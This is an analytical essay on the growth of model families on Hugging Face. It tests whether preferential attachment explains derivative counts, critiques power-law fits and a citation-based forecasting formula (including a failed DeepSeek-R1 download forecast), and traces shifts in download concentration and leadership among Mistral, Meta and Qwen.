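Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied all of these steps to 927 network datasets. The power law was plausible in 33% of them, and only 4% met the strictest criteria. The lognormal fitted better in 45% and the power law in 12%, while neither fitted clearly better in the rest. Nearly 31% of the datasets had a typical exponent below 2, but only a few of these showed even weak evidence of a power law.

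Wei and colleagues report the exponent, the minimum and the distance. They don't compare the power law with a lognormal or any other curve, and they give no p-value, margin of error or number of models in the tail. The tail probably contains around 10,000 models, because an exponent close to 2 implies that roughly one parent in six has five or more children. In a sample of that size from a true power law, the distance would exceed about 0.012 less than 10% of the time, so the reported distance of 0.0198 would probably fail a goodness-of-fit test. The curve is still a good summary of the data, because it is never more than two percentage points off, and with 10,000 models the test detects very small departures. But the paper's phrase "broadly consistent with a power-law distribution" is about as strong a claim as the fit can support.

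Even if the lognormal clearly fit better, that wouldn't rule out preferential attachment. *Identifying time dependence in network growth* (2020) cites work by Sheridan and Onodera in which preferential attachment, combined with a certain kind of growth, produces lognormal child counts.

### Why the exponent might be below 2

The share of childless models can be used to predict the exponent without relying on the tail. If attachment is proportional to k + a and each model brings one link, 91% of models are childless when a is about 0.11, and the exponent should then be 2.11. Including the 1.87 million models without links only changes the prediction to 2.10, because it raises the childless share to 98% but also lowers the number of links per model. The simple rule comes fairly close, but the measured exponent is about 0.19 lower than predicted.

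Some of the gap is due to the fitting. *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits* (Wang, 2026) analyzed networks grown by this kind of attachment and found that the usual fitting procedure gives biased exponents. The attachment rule produces a power law only when k is large, and the procedure tends to start the fit at a k where departures from a power law still affect the fit. For child counts with a true exponent of 2.11, a fit from five children upward gives about 2.03, and for a true exponent of 2, about 1.95.

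Neither figure is as low as 1.92. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rest of the gap from 2.03, since the standard error would be only about 0.03 even if the tail contained just 1,000 models. The choice of fitting method could matter more. Wang fitted 3,440 sets of link counts from real networks in two ways, and for 10.6% of the sets the two exponents fell on opposite sides of 3, which network scientists treat as an important boundary.

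Parent tags that list the root of a family instead of the direct parent could also lower the exponent, because they move children from models with few derivatives to models with many. Nobody has corrected the network for this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Another possibility is that the number of potential parents grows more slowly than the number of derivatives. Adapters and quantizations rarely have derivatives of their own, so the main candidates are base models and fine-tunes. If the number of candidates does grow more slowly, Yule's argument applies, and the exponent is 1 plus the ratio of the candidates' growth rate to the derivatives' growth rate. An exponent of 1.92 would require only a small difference, with candidates growing at 92% of the rate of derivatives.

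Some evidence suggests that base models are becoming a smaller share of the total. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) mapped the links among models and datasets on the Hub in June 2025. Of its 334,020 models, 28,384 (8.5%) were base models. Seven months later, models without a parent made up about 4.7% of Wei and colleagues' network. However, the two groups collected their links differently, and the 4.7% depends on the guess that Wei and colleagues counted some models twice. If all 61,386 of their "base models" really are base models, the share hasn't fallen.

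Differences in fitness would also make the tail heavier. Golosovsky (2018) showed in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* that when fitness alone drives growth, the constant *a* mainly reflects how unequal the fitnesses are, with a smaller *a* meaning more inequality. Golosovsky notes that the measured value is about 1 in many networks. The 0.11 implied by the childless share would mean that AI models are unusually unequal in fitness, which seems plausible because the same site hosts both Alibaba's language models and students' homework.

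Wu and colleagues found that popular models on the Hub have longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code. These could be signs of fitness, though developers may also write better documentation after a model becomes popular. They measured popularity by downloads and likes, so their results may not apply to derivatives. In any case, unequal fitness can bring the exponent close to 2 but can't keep it below 2 indefinitely, for the same reason that proportional attachment can't.

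If a model's rate of gaining derivatives rose more than proportionally with the number it already had, the effect would be similar for a while, until nearly all new derivatives came from a single model. A steady rise in the leading model's share of new derivatives would be a sign of this, but detecting it would take more than one snapshot. Several of these explanations may be true at once.

### Do new models take over from their parents?

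Wei and colleagues were mainly interested in models that redirect later development, which they call disruptive. They examined the 29,286 models that have both a parent and children, and looked at the derivatives that appeared within 90 days of each one's release. Let X be the number made from the new model but not its parent, Z the number made from the parent but not the new model, and Y the number made from both. Their disruption index is

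(X − Z)/(X + Y + Z).

The index is 1 if all the derivatives come from the new model and −1 if they all come from its parent. If the new model gains two derivatives while its parent gains ten, the index is −0.67.

The average score was −0.53, with a large peak near −1 and a small one near 1. Fine-tunes scored highest and adapters lowest. Large models scored slightly higher than small ones, with a median of −0.80 above 10 billion parameters and −0.96 below 1 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that most models consolidate existing lines of development and that the community is strongly path-dependent, meaning early choices constrain later ones.

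The index is a weaker test of path dependence than it may appear. Scientists borrowed it from citation analysis, where a paper can cite both an earlier paper and that paper's sources. Most AI models have only one parent, so Y is nearly always zero and the index only compares how many derivatives the new model and its parent gained. A new fine-tune of a popular model would score close to −1 under preferential attachment, but it would also score close to −1 if people ignored popularity and chose the parent because it was more useful.

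In the paper, models with more children also tend to score higher, and the trend line crosses zero at about 149 children. Some of this follows from how the score is defined, since a model needs many derivatives to outdo a popular parent.

The models that score near 1 are more interesting. Under proportional attachment, a newcomer should almost never attract more derivatives in its first 90 days than a parent that already has hundreds, so if this happens often, fitness must matter a great deal. But a model can easily score high if its parent is obscure, and the paper doesn't report how many children the parents of these models had.

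### Measuring attachment from dated links

The most direct test of preferential attachment is to compare how many children each model has with how many it gains soon afterwards. Jeong, Néda and Barabási introduced a standard version of this test in 2003. Researchers have used dated links to measure attachment in many kinds of network (*Network Growth From Global and Local Influential Nodes*, 2021).

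Few models have many children, so the growth rates at high child counts are noisy. Adding up the rates for all counts up to k gives a smoother curve. If the rate rises as k to the power γ, this sum rises as k to the power γ + 1.

If a is 0.11, as estimated from the childless models, this test should show that a model with one child gains children about ten times as fast as a model with none, and a model with ten children about 92 times as fast. A much smaller difference would count against the rule, even if the distribution of child counts matched the rule's prediction.

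*Time evolution of the hierarchical networks between PubMed MeSH terms* (2019) used a similar method on the subject headings that index medical papers. These headings form a hierarchy of parents and children, much like model families. The study first tested its measure on 10,000 simulated attachments, and the measure gave the expected results for both random and proportional growth. A study of the Hub would need the same kind of check.

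PAFit, a method published by Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira in 2015, estimates a separate rate for each child count instead of assuming that the rate follows a power of k. The estimates are the values that make the whole dated sequence of links most probable. A later version also estimates each item's fitness, which requires assumptions about how fitness is distributed.

These methods would be difficult to use on the Hub. One person can upload dozens of derivatives of the same model in a day after choosing the parent once. Deletions are also common. Over three weeks in the summer of 2025, Rahman and colleagues saw an average of 3,843 new models and 779 deletions a day. A study would therefore need frequent snapshots, and it could limit the effect of bulk uploads by counting each account once per parent.

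No one seems to have published a test of whether models with more fine-tunes gain new ones faster, on Hugging Face or any other model hub. Bhandari and colleagues came closest by fitting a growth curve to each base model's fine-tunes, but they didn't test this.

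## A forecast of derivatives borrowed from scientific citations

The growth curve that Bhandari and colleagues fitted comes from the study of scientific citations. In *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, Wang, Song and Barabási (2013) tried to predict a paper's eventual citations from its first few years, and tested their method on the Physical Review journals. Base models attract fine-tunes much as papers attract citations, in that a few get thousands and most are soon forgotten. If the same curve worked for both, researchers could use it to predict within months which models would have the most derivatives.

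### The formula

Wang and colleagues start from preferential attachment with fitness, as in the model of Bianconi and Barabási. They multiply it by an ageing term because a paper's novelty fades as later work absorbs its ideas. To separate ageing from popularity, they took papers with the same number of earlier citations, such as 20, and recorded how old each was when the next citation arrived. The logarithms of those ages followed a bell curve, so the ageing term is lognormal, rising quickly and then falling with a long tail.

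Shen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes*, write the rate of growth as

dc/dt = L × f(t) × (m + c),

where c is the number of citations so far, L is the fitness and f(t) is the lognormal ageing curve. The constant m lets an uncited paper get its first citation, like the constant a in attachment proportional to k + a. Dividing both sides by m + c turns the left side into the growth rate of ln(m + c). Adding up that growth from publication to age t gives

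ln((m + c)/m) = L × F((ln t − u)/s),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Solving for c gives

c(t) = m × (exp(L × F((ln t − u)/s)) − 1).

Each paper has its own u, s and L. A larger immediacy u means a slower start, and the longevity s sets how widely the citations are spread over time. As the paper ages, F approaches 1, so the final total is m × (e^L − 1), which depends on the fitness L but not on u or s. As Wang and colleagues define it, L is relative to the fitness of other papers and also rises with the growth rate of the whole literature.

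They set m at 30, roughly the number of references in a typical paper. For one physics paper, they estimated L at 2.87, which implies an eventual total of about 500 citations.

Bhandari and colleagues set m at 1 for fine-tunes. The table shows two invented base models with this m, an s of 1, and e^u equal to six months.

| Age in months | Fine-tunes if L = 5 | Fine-tunes if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
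| 6 (e^u) | 11 | 32 |
| 12 | 43 | 198 |
| 24 | 97 | 613 |
| Final total | 147 | 1,096 |

At time e^u, F is one half, so the count is e^(L/2) − 1. That is roughly the square root of the final total, which is 8% of the total for the first model and 3% for the second. For a popular model, most of the growth therefore comes well after e^u, although Bhandari and colleagues describe u as governing the time to peak adoption.

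The table also shows why early forecasts are difficult. After three months the two models have two and five fine-tunes, a difference that could easily be chance, yet one will end up with more than seven times as many as the other. Forecasts are also sensitive to small errors in L, since the final total doubles if L is 7.7 instead of 7.

### How well it predicts citations

Wang and colleagues tested the formula on physics papers from the 1960s that had at least ten citations in their first five years. They fitted the formula's three numbers to each paper's early record and predicted its citations 30 years after publication. For 93.5% of papers, the actual count was within two standard deviations of the prediction. Three standard growth curves from other fields each underestimated the citations of more than half of the papers by more than two standard deviations.

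They also tried the formula without preferential attachment, keeping only fitness and ageing. This version did as well as the full formula for papers that would end up with fewer than about 8.5 citations, but it failed for those with medium or high totals. This is some evidence that preferential attachment matters, at least for papers.

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*. For 14.75% of papers, the fit returned a fitness above 10 and an immediacy above 5, with enormous prediction errors. With m at 30, a fitness of 10 implies about 660,000 citations. They found that using a paper's short-term citation count as the estimate of its long-term total was more accurate than using the formula.

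The original team replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that these errors came from overfitting, which standard methods avoid. Shen and colleagues had already described one such method, which first estimates how fitness is distributed across all papers, then uses that distribution to pull extreme individual estimates towards typical values. Without this step, the formula did well on most papers but had very large errors on a handful, because the predicted count depends exponentially on L. Adding the step made the formula perform better than all the other methods they tried.

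Even the improved version may not help with the papers that matter most. *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (Reia and Fontanari, 2021) followed 4,669 physics papers for 50 years and grouped them by the shape of their citation histories. One group of 374 papers had received only about 7% of their eventual citations after two years, and a paper in this group had about a 60% chance of being among the most cited tenth. Citation counts from those first two years didn't distinguish these papers from the rest. Trained on ten years of data, the formula missed their 50-year totals by about 40% on average, though it still predicted them better than the alternatives did.

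### Fits to fine-tune counts

Bhandari and colleagues fitted the formula to each base model's cumulative number of fine-tunes at the end of each month after release. They warn that inconsistent labels may have hidden some fine-tunes, but conclude that the formula fits most models reasonably well.

Many of those models are very easy to fit, because almost any curve with three adjustable numbers can describe a model that gets one or two fine-tunes and then no more. The paper reports that fitness values cluster near 1 or below, and when m is 1, a fitness of 1 implies a final total of 1.7 fine-tunes.

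The paper also lists the results for the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, where a forecast would be most useful. L is between 9 and 24 for 29 of these models, above 100,000 for nine, and in between for two, at 69 and 32,059. The other ten, which the paper marks as failures, all have the same three values, 0.5, 2.0 and 0.5. These are probably the fitting program's starting values.

The ten models the method failed on, which include Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, were all released between July and September 2024. They had at most about seven monthly counts when the paper came out in February 2025. The other 40 models are all older, so the method failed on the newest models, whose future was least certain.

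Most of the successful fits can't be right either, at least as forecasts. 28 of the 50 fits imply more fine-tunes of a single base model than the Hub had models of any kind in October 2026. Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model, has an L of 21.2, which implies that it will eventually have 1.7 billion fine-tunes. OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper-small has an L of 294,605, which implies a final total with about 128,000 digits.

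The paper also seems to give the wrong unit for t. It says months, but the formula would then predict 6.4 million fine-tunes of Qwen1.5-0.5B after a year, far more than the number of models on the Hub at the time. If t is in years, as in studies of citations, the formula predicts a more believable 41,000, and the other fits also look sensible. The final totals don't depend on the unit, so they remain impossible, though the formula would take a very long time to reach them. With t in years, it still predicts 1.2 million fine-tunes of Qwen1.5-0.5B within five years.

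Whisper-small shows how the fitting goes wrong. Its u is 90.9, which puts e^u at about 3 × 10^39 years. All the observed data therefore fall at the far left of the ageing curve, where F is about 0.00003. Multiplying F by the enormous L gives about 9, and the formula then gives an ordinary count of roughly 7,500 fine-tunes. Many other pairs of huge L and u would give nearly the same curve over the first few years, so the data don't determine either number. The fit also shows no sign that interest in the model will ever run out.

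Wang, Mei and Hicks had found the same problem in citations a decade earlier. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the extreme values to sudden jumps and unusual trajectories, and suggest such cases may need additional constraints. They don't mention using the correction that Shen and colleagues had published.

Some of the jumps may not reflect interest in the model. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) attribute a spike in new Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam, which remained even after they excluded derivatives with very few downloads. The formula would count a burst of automated uploads as evidence of high fitness.

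### What a good fit can show

Even a sensible fit would be weak evidence that derivatives spread by preferential attachment. The formula has three free parameters for each base model, and most records contain a few dozen monthly counts at best. Cumulative counts never fall, which makes them look smooth, and Bhandari and colleagues plot them on a logarithmic scale, where a twofold error looks small. They report no measure of error for the fits and don't compare the formula with a simpler curve.

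A different mechanism can produce nearly the same curve. Reia and Fontanari fitted their citation histories with an epidemic model, in which papers that have already cited a work "infect" a limited pool of future papers until their influence wears off. Like the citation formula, this model has three free numbers per paper, and the two produced practically indistinguishable curves. In both, past citations attract new ones, but fixed quality combined with the right pattern of ageing could also produce the same curve.

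In a better test of the formula, Wang and colleagues selected papers with a fitness close to 1 from three journals. The papers' citation counts differed early on but became more alike over 20 years. Among papers with similar counts after two years, the counts later diverged. This supports the view that L measures something lasting about a paper, although L itself came from the citation record.

Bhandari and colleagues looked for the same convergence among base models from different companies, and reported that the distributions of their fine-tune counts grew more alike over a year. But they included every model with a fitness between 1 and 10. At m = 1, that range covers final totals from about 2 to 22,000, so the formula doesn't predict that these models will converge.

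### The forecast for DeepSeek-R1

Bhandari and colleagues also applied the formula to downloads, which they began to record daily in September 2024, but it didn't fit these well. They attribute the poor fit to the many records that start long after the model's release and so miss the first and steepest part of the curve. The website that displays their curves, *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on Hugging Face* (2025), includes only models released after recording began. This avoids missing starts but leaves less than six months of data for any model.

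They were more satisfied with the fits for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. From 20 days of data, they predicted that R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads on the Hub within 75 days, or by early April.

R1 had far fewer than that. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put its total at 10.9 million in September 2025, when it was the most popular model of its kind on the Hub. By 23 May 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, the total had reached 24.8 million.

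These are the Hub's usual counts. In the cleaned logs that Longpre and colleagues used, R1 accounted for 2.8% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. They counted 2.2 billion downloads across models of all ages, so R1 had at most 62 million.

| What the count covers | Date | Downloads | Forecast divided by count |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, from Scientific American | September 2025 | 10.9 million | 119 |
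| R1, from Lambert and Brand | May 2026 | 24.8 million | 52 |
| R1, upper limit from Longpre and colleagues | August 2025 | 62 million | 21 |
| All DeepSeek models, from Lambert and Brand | January 2026 | 128.2 million | 10 |
| About 1,500 leading language models, from Lambert and Brand | March 2025 | 339 million | 4 |

All of these dates except the last are months after the forecast's deadline, so the comparison favors the forecast. The last figure may be somewhat low because Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their older data, but it covers every major open-weight language model since late 2023.

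The forecast would probably have been missed even if it had included copies and derivatives. A week after R1's release, fdaudens reported on Hugging Face that DeepSeek's eight original R1 models had been downloaded 540,000 times and their more than 550 derivatives 2.5 million times. If all DeepSeek models had kept the same ratio of derivative to original downloads, they and their derivatives would have had about 720 million downloads by January 2026. That is little more than half the number forecast, nine months after the forecast's date.

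Confusing the Hub's two download counts doesn't explain the error either, because the 30-day and all-time counts are the same for a model that is 20 days old. With an older model, someone could easily record the 30-day count by mistake, since the Hub's software returns the all-time count only on request, as a reply in the forum thread *I tried querying downloads_all_time for some models using HF API Model Info* explains.

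The formula itself is a more likely cause. With m at 1 and counts in the millions, the final total is roughly the current count raised to the power 1/F. For a hypothetical model with two million downloads after 20 days, the final total is about 10 million if F has reached 0.9 by then, but about a billion if F has reached only 0.7. Twenty days of steep growth provide very little information about which value is right, so a curve can closely match the observed downloads and still get the final total wrong by a factor of 100.

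Downloads in the first weeks were a poor guide to later downloads for other models too. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 times that level after a week to 0.8 times after 90 days, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 to 9.6 times. A simple comparison with earlier models would at least have ruled out a billion downloads. In *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*, Lambert (2026) calls OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B truly exceptional, and it had 6.5 million downloads after 60 days and 10 million after 90.

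## Five years of downloads and the replacement of leading models

If models became popular mainly because they were already popular, the companies that led the Hub in 2021 should still lead it. Parent links are too incomplete to check this over several years, but download records go back to June 2020. Longpre and colleagues tracked weekly downloads from then until August 2025 for 851,000 models, which account for 97.6% of all downloads.

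### Two measures of concentration

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of all developers' market shares. If one developer has 70% of downloads and three others have 10% each, the index is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.52. This is also the probability that two randomly chosen downloads went to the same developer. The index is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 when many developers have tiny shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same value, about two in this case.

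The Gini coefficient is the average difference between the shares of two randomly chosen developers, divided by twice the mean share. It is 0 when all developers have the same share and approaches 1 when one developer out of many has everything. For the same four developers, it is 0.45.

If sixteen more developers then publish models that nobody downloads, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index stays at 0.52, but the Gini coefficient rises to 0.89. Most models on the Hub have hardly any downloads, so their Gini coefficient is bound to be high, and it depends on how many downloads researchers require before they include a model. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is more useful for seeing whether the leaders' share of downloads is growing or shrinking.

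### A fall after 2022 and a rise in 2025

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had more than 90%. Three quarters of downloads were of models that classify text or turn it into numbers for a search engine, such as Google's BERT. Longpre and colleagues put the Herfindahl–Hirschman index in 2021 at about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but they probably swapped the two figures. The index can't exceed the largest share, so 0.6 would require a single developer to have at least 60% of downloads, the most that Google, Meta and OpenAI had together.

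Stable Diffusion came next, and hobbyists could adapt it to particular artistic styles. Image generators rose from 0.3% of downloads before 2023 to 27.9% in 2023. Developers outside the top 20 increased their share from about 20% to more than 50%, and concentration fell, most steeply in early 2024.

Downloads began to concentrate again in 2025, but with different leaders. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of downloads. The largest share, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other people's models. Google had the largest share over the whole five years, at 6.5%, but Google, Meta and OpenAI weren't among the ten leading developers of these newer models.

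The Hub was still far less concentrated than in 2021. The concentration index for the newer models, estimated from the shares of the ten leading developers, was about 0.05, the value it would have if roughly twenty developers had equal shares.

Some of this turnover comes from the method. The main analysis counts only downloads from a model's first year, so every model drops out after a year and new models must take its place. The method doesn't force companies to be replaced, since Google could have released a new leading model every year. The decline of the three American companies is therefore better evidence of real change than the turnover of individual models.

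In a later revision, Longpre and colleagues repeated the analysis with a six-month window and with no window. They report the same fall and renewed rise both times, but without a window, BERT and other old models remain prominent throughout.

According to the revision, the history is also limited to models that were still public when the data were collected. It therefore omits the original page of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which its publisher withdrew, but includes two re-uploads that rank among the ten most downloaded "new" models of 2024–25. Omitting a leading model makes downloads in the middle years look less concentrated than they were.

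### Why attachment to past popularity isn't enough

Preferential attachment would be compatible with a gradual fall in concentration, because it allows the leaders' shares to shrink. Under Simon's rule, a family's expected size grows in proportion to the total raised to the power 1 − p, where p is the share of arrivals that start new families. Its expected share therefore falls in proportion to the total raised to the power −p. If p is 0.1 and the total grows tenfold, a leader loses about a fifth of its share to new families.

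But under the rule, the order of the leaders stays almost unchanged, and a combined share of 40% to 60% can't easily shrink to a marginal one within a few years. The rise in 2025 is even harder to explain with the rule, because newcomers caused it.

Fitness and ageing could account for both changes. Suppose that a model's attractiveness is its fitness times its popularity, and that ageing halves this attractiveness every three months. A year-old model then needs sixteen times the popularity of an equally fit new one to attract users at the same rate. Past leaders eventually lose their appeal, however large their lead was, and each year's models compete mostly with each other. Concentration then depends on how much those models differ in fitness. It would be low when thousands of people publish similar image adapters, and high when two companies release language models that are clearly better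 than the rest.

Testing this explanation requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from downloads. Lambert and Brand take one from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which. The best Chinese open-weight model overtook the best American one there in December 2024, and Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. The fitness explanation predicts this order, with the lead in quality coming before the lead in downloads.

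The match is imperfect, though. DeepSeek's V3 took the lead on Arena, but Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for most of the growth in Chinese downloads. Qwen's share of new derivatives had also started to rise after a release in September 2024, before V3 took the lead.

New kinds of demand also explain some of the turnover. BERT doesn't generate images, so Google would have lost share when image generation took off even if every BERT user had kept using it. Models that classify or encode text fell from 75.2% of downloads to 22.9% by 2025. Concentration within each type of model would be a fairer test of whether newcomers displaced the old leaders, but Longpre and colleagues report it only for all types together.

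### Comparing lists of the top 1,000

In *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular models on the Hub stay popular. They reasoned that this should happen if popularity influences the choice of a model more than maintenance or quality does. They had found that claim, which was based on interviews with engineers, in a review of 18 earlier papers. They compared the 1,000 most downloaded models at four dates between June 2022 and April 2024, and did the same for NPM, a site for sharing JavaScript software.

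About half of the Hub's list changed from each date to the next. Over the four dates, 2,535 different models appeared on it, compared with 1,127 packages on NPM's list. Each total would be 1,000 if the list never changed and 4,000 if it were entirely new each time. On average, each Hub list after the first had about 510 models that had never appeared before, compared with about 40 packages on NPM's.

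The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The first two lists for the Hub came from partial datasets, one with 10,406 models and the other with 15,913 models from five sites. The third came from a dataset with 281,276 models from the Hub alone. A popular model missing from a partial dataset would look like a newcomer when it appeared in a fuller one. Many more models than packages also returned to the list after dropping out, as would happen if the data had gaps. The change between October 2023 and April 2024 is the most reliable because neither of those lists came from a small sample.

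The cleaned logs also show high turnover. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and found 2,875 different ones, which spent an average of about 18 weeks each on the list. All 2,875 together had 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) attributes that 49.6% to the top 200 models alone, which overstates the concentration considerably.

Jones and colleagues also found that, among the 15,000 most downloaded models, those with more downloads tended to have more direct descendants, but the relationship was weak. The slope on logarithmic scales was 0.15, so a model with ten times as many downloads had only about 40% more direct descendants. Download histories are therefore a poor substitute for a direct test of whether derivatives attract more derivatives.

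### Large families and adoption per model

Liu (2025), in *Fine-Tuning*, studied 63,767 models in 14,581 families on the Hub and found that models in larger families had fewer downloads. Liu attributes this to competition between models in the same family. A large family might have been expected to help its members, because more people know the base model and more tools support it.

If this carried over to derivatives, large families would grow less than proportionally to their size. For example, if doubling a family's size cut each member's downloads by a fifth, the family's total downloads would rise by 60% instead of 100%. Krapivsky and colleagues analyzed this slower attachment, which prevents a true power law.

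Competition isn't the only possible reason. A popular base model attracts students' experiments and many near-identical quantized copies. Those that go unused would lower the family's average downloads per model even if no model took users from another.

Liu also found that fine-tunes had more downloads when the original model had more likes and more links to academic papers. Liu treats these as signs of quality, but likes also show users what is popular, so this result doesn't distinguish between users choosing a model for its quality and users copying each other. Families that covered more tasks and model sizes had more total downloads, but only up to a point.

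### Three leaders in just over two years

Lambert and Brand's monthly record of new derivatives addresses the original question more directly than any download count. They tracked derivatives of about 1,500 major language models, excluding those with five or fewer downloads and copies that only convert a model for use on personal computers. The share of new derivatives based on models from the French company Mistral peaked at 57% in December 2023. Meta's share reached 44% in August 2024 and later fell to 11%. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

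Qwen's rise would be extremely unlikely under preferential attachment among companies. If Qwen also had about 1% of existing derivatives in January 2024, and its chance of getting each new one equalled its current share, its expected share would stay at 1%. Its chance of ever reaching 69% could then be at most one in 69, because a higher chance would push the expected share above 1%. With thousands of derivatives already in place, the chance would be far lower still, because each new one would barely change the shares.

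Unlike a single model, a company can gain share by continuing to release new models for developers to build on, even if none of them is exceptionally attractive. Alibaba had released more than 460 Qwen models by August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A developer who wanted a small model for a phone or a large one for a server could find a recent Qwen model of the right size.

Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best model available. If everyone did that, a model only slightly better than its rivals would get nearly all new derivatives until a better one appeared. New derivatives would then be highly concentrated, and leading models would be replaced quickly, even if no one copied other people's choices.

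Former leading models still attract new derivatives. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each accounted for about 10% of them from May 2025 to March 2026, despite few new releases. Early in 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* said that displacing Qwen that year looked impossible. But Mistral had lost its lead in less than a year, though its range of models was much narrower than Qwen's.

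### Does Qwen's steady growth fit proportional attachment?

Qwen had 151,448 derivatives on the Hub by August 2026, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. That was 4.7 times as many as Llama. From January through July, Qwen gained between 180 and 210 derivatives a day.

These numbers depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. In the spring, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. Fortune reports that Alibaba's own figure in August was more than 300,000.

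A steady daily number of new derivatives seems to conflict with proportional growth, in which a larger family grows faster. At 195 new derivatives a day, Qwen would have had about 110,000 at the start of the year and grown by 38% in seven months to reach 151,448. If the daily number had risen in proportion, it would have gone from about 166 to 228, a wider range than the one reported.

But preferential attachment concerns a family's share of new models. If Qwen's share of all models is stable and the Hub adds a constant number of models each day, Qwen should also gain a constant number each day. Its daily gain would rise only if the Hub's did.

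The Hub's growth had stopped speeding up by 2026. According to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025), the first million models took more than 1,000 days from March 2022, and the second million took 335 days, or about 3,000 a day. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the summer report, gives 2.43 million models at the start of the period and 2.96 million at the end. That is about 2,500 a day over seven months. With the platform growing at this fairly steady pace, a constant 195 a day is compatible with preferential attachment.

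Qwen probably grew somewhat faster than its size alone would predict. Its derivatives were about 4.5% of all models on the Hub in January and 5.1% in August, but they made up 7.8% of the Hub's net growth in between. Part of the difference comes from deletions, which make net growth smaller than the number of new models. If people deleted about 780 models a day, as Rahman and colleagues observed in the summer of 2025, Qwen's share of new models was about 6%, still above its share of all models.

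Wu and colleagues counted 2,669,509 models on 28 February, which means that the Hub grew by about 4,100 models a day in January and February but only about 1,900 a day from March to July. If Qwen's gains had depended on its share of the Hub, they should have roughly halved too, unless the slowdown came from mass deletions or fewer uploads of unrelated models. The reported range of 180 to 210 does not suggest such a fall.

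Comparing Qwen with Llama avoids the problem of the Hub's total. Under preferential attachment, the ratio of Qwen's new derivatives to Llama's should match the ratio of their existing ones, which was 4.7 in August. From May 2025 to March 2026, Qwen usually had at least 40% of new derivatives and Llama about 10%, a ratio of four or more. In February 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5, the ratio was about six. Both ratios are close to 4.7, given that the two sources count derivatives differently.

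This agreement is weak evidence, though, because a lasting difference in quality would also produce it. Changes of leader are more informative than stable periods, and the change in 2024 is some evidence that popularity alone doesn't determine which model leads.

### Downloads that nobody chose

The usual download counts, unlike the filtered ones, suggest that early leaders keep their lead. According to The AI Wire, none of the 25 most downloaded models in the summer report dates from 2026, and thirteen date from 2022. Only one of the 25 is also among the 25 most liked, and 1.5% of repositories account for nearly all downloads.

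The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into numbers for a search engine, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months and 5,156 likes. Those downloads equal more than two thirds of the cleaned total for all models over five years. The count is probably this high because many programs contain the model's name and fetch it whenever they run on a new machine, not because people chose it that many times.

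Automated downloads of this kind can look almost exactly like preferential attachment. Suppose that 1,000 programs fetch one model every day and 100 programs fetch another. The first model gains downloads ten times as fast and soon has ten times as many, so a plot of new downloads against past downloads has a slope of 1, even though nobody made a new decision after writing the programs. Counting one download per user per day removes repeats within a day, but an automated test that runs every day still adds 365 downloads a year.

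The one-year window doesn't remove all of this traffic either. The ten most downloaded models of all time in Longpre and colleagues' filtered data still include repositories called "dependencies" and "misc", names that suggest files fetched by other software, and adetailer, a set of small models that image-generation programs use to find faces.

Downloads that come from default settings are different because each may represent a real new user. Someone who installs a search program gets whichever model its author picked and may never compare it with another. If the author picked the model because it was popular, every user's download repeats that one act of copying, but if the author tested several models and kept the best, the same download pattern reflects quality.

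Derivatives can be produced automatically too. The AI Wire reports 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, and Qwen published only 54 of them. An account that automatically converts every well-known new model would add to Qwen's total without choosing Qwen over a competitor. The third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, which mainly publishes quantized and ready-to-train copies of other developers' models.

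OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by various companies, measures how much text models process, so its data avoid the problem of repeated downloads. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of open-weight model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, while Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives. A model that Xiaomi released in December 2025 had a 27.2% share by January 2026. Leaders can evidently change within months when users can switch without downloading anything. But the data cover only the ten most used open-weight models each month, so zero means that no Meta model was among them. Longpre and colleagues also consider OpenRouter unrepresentative, partly because it favors models that aren't available through other paid services.

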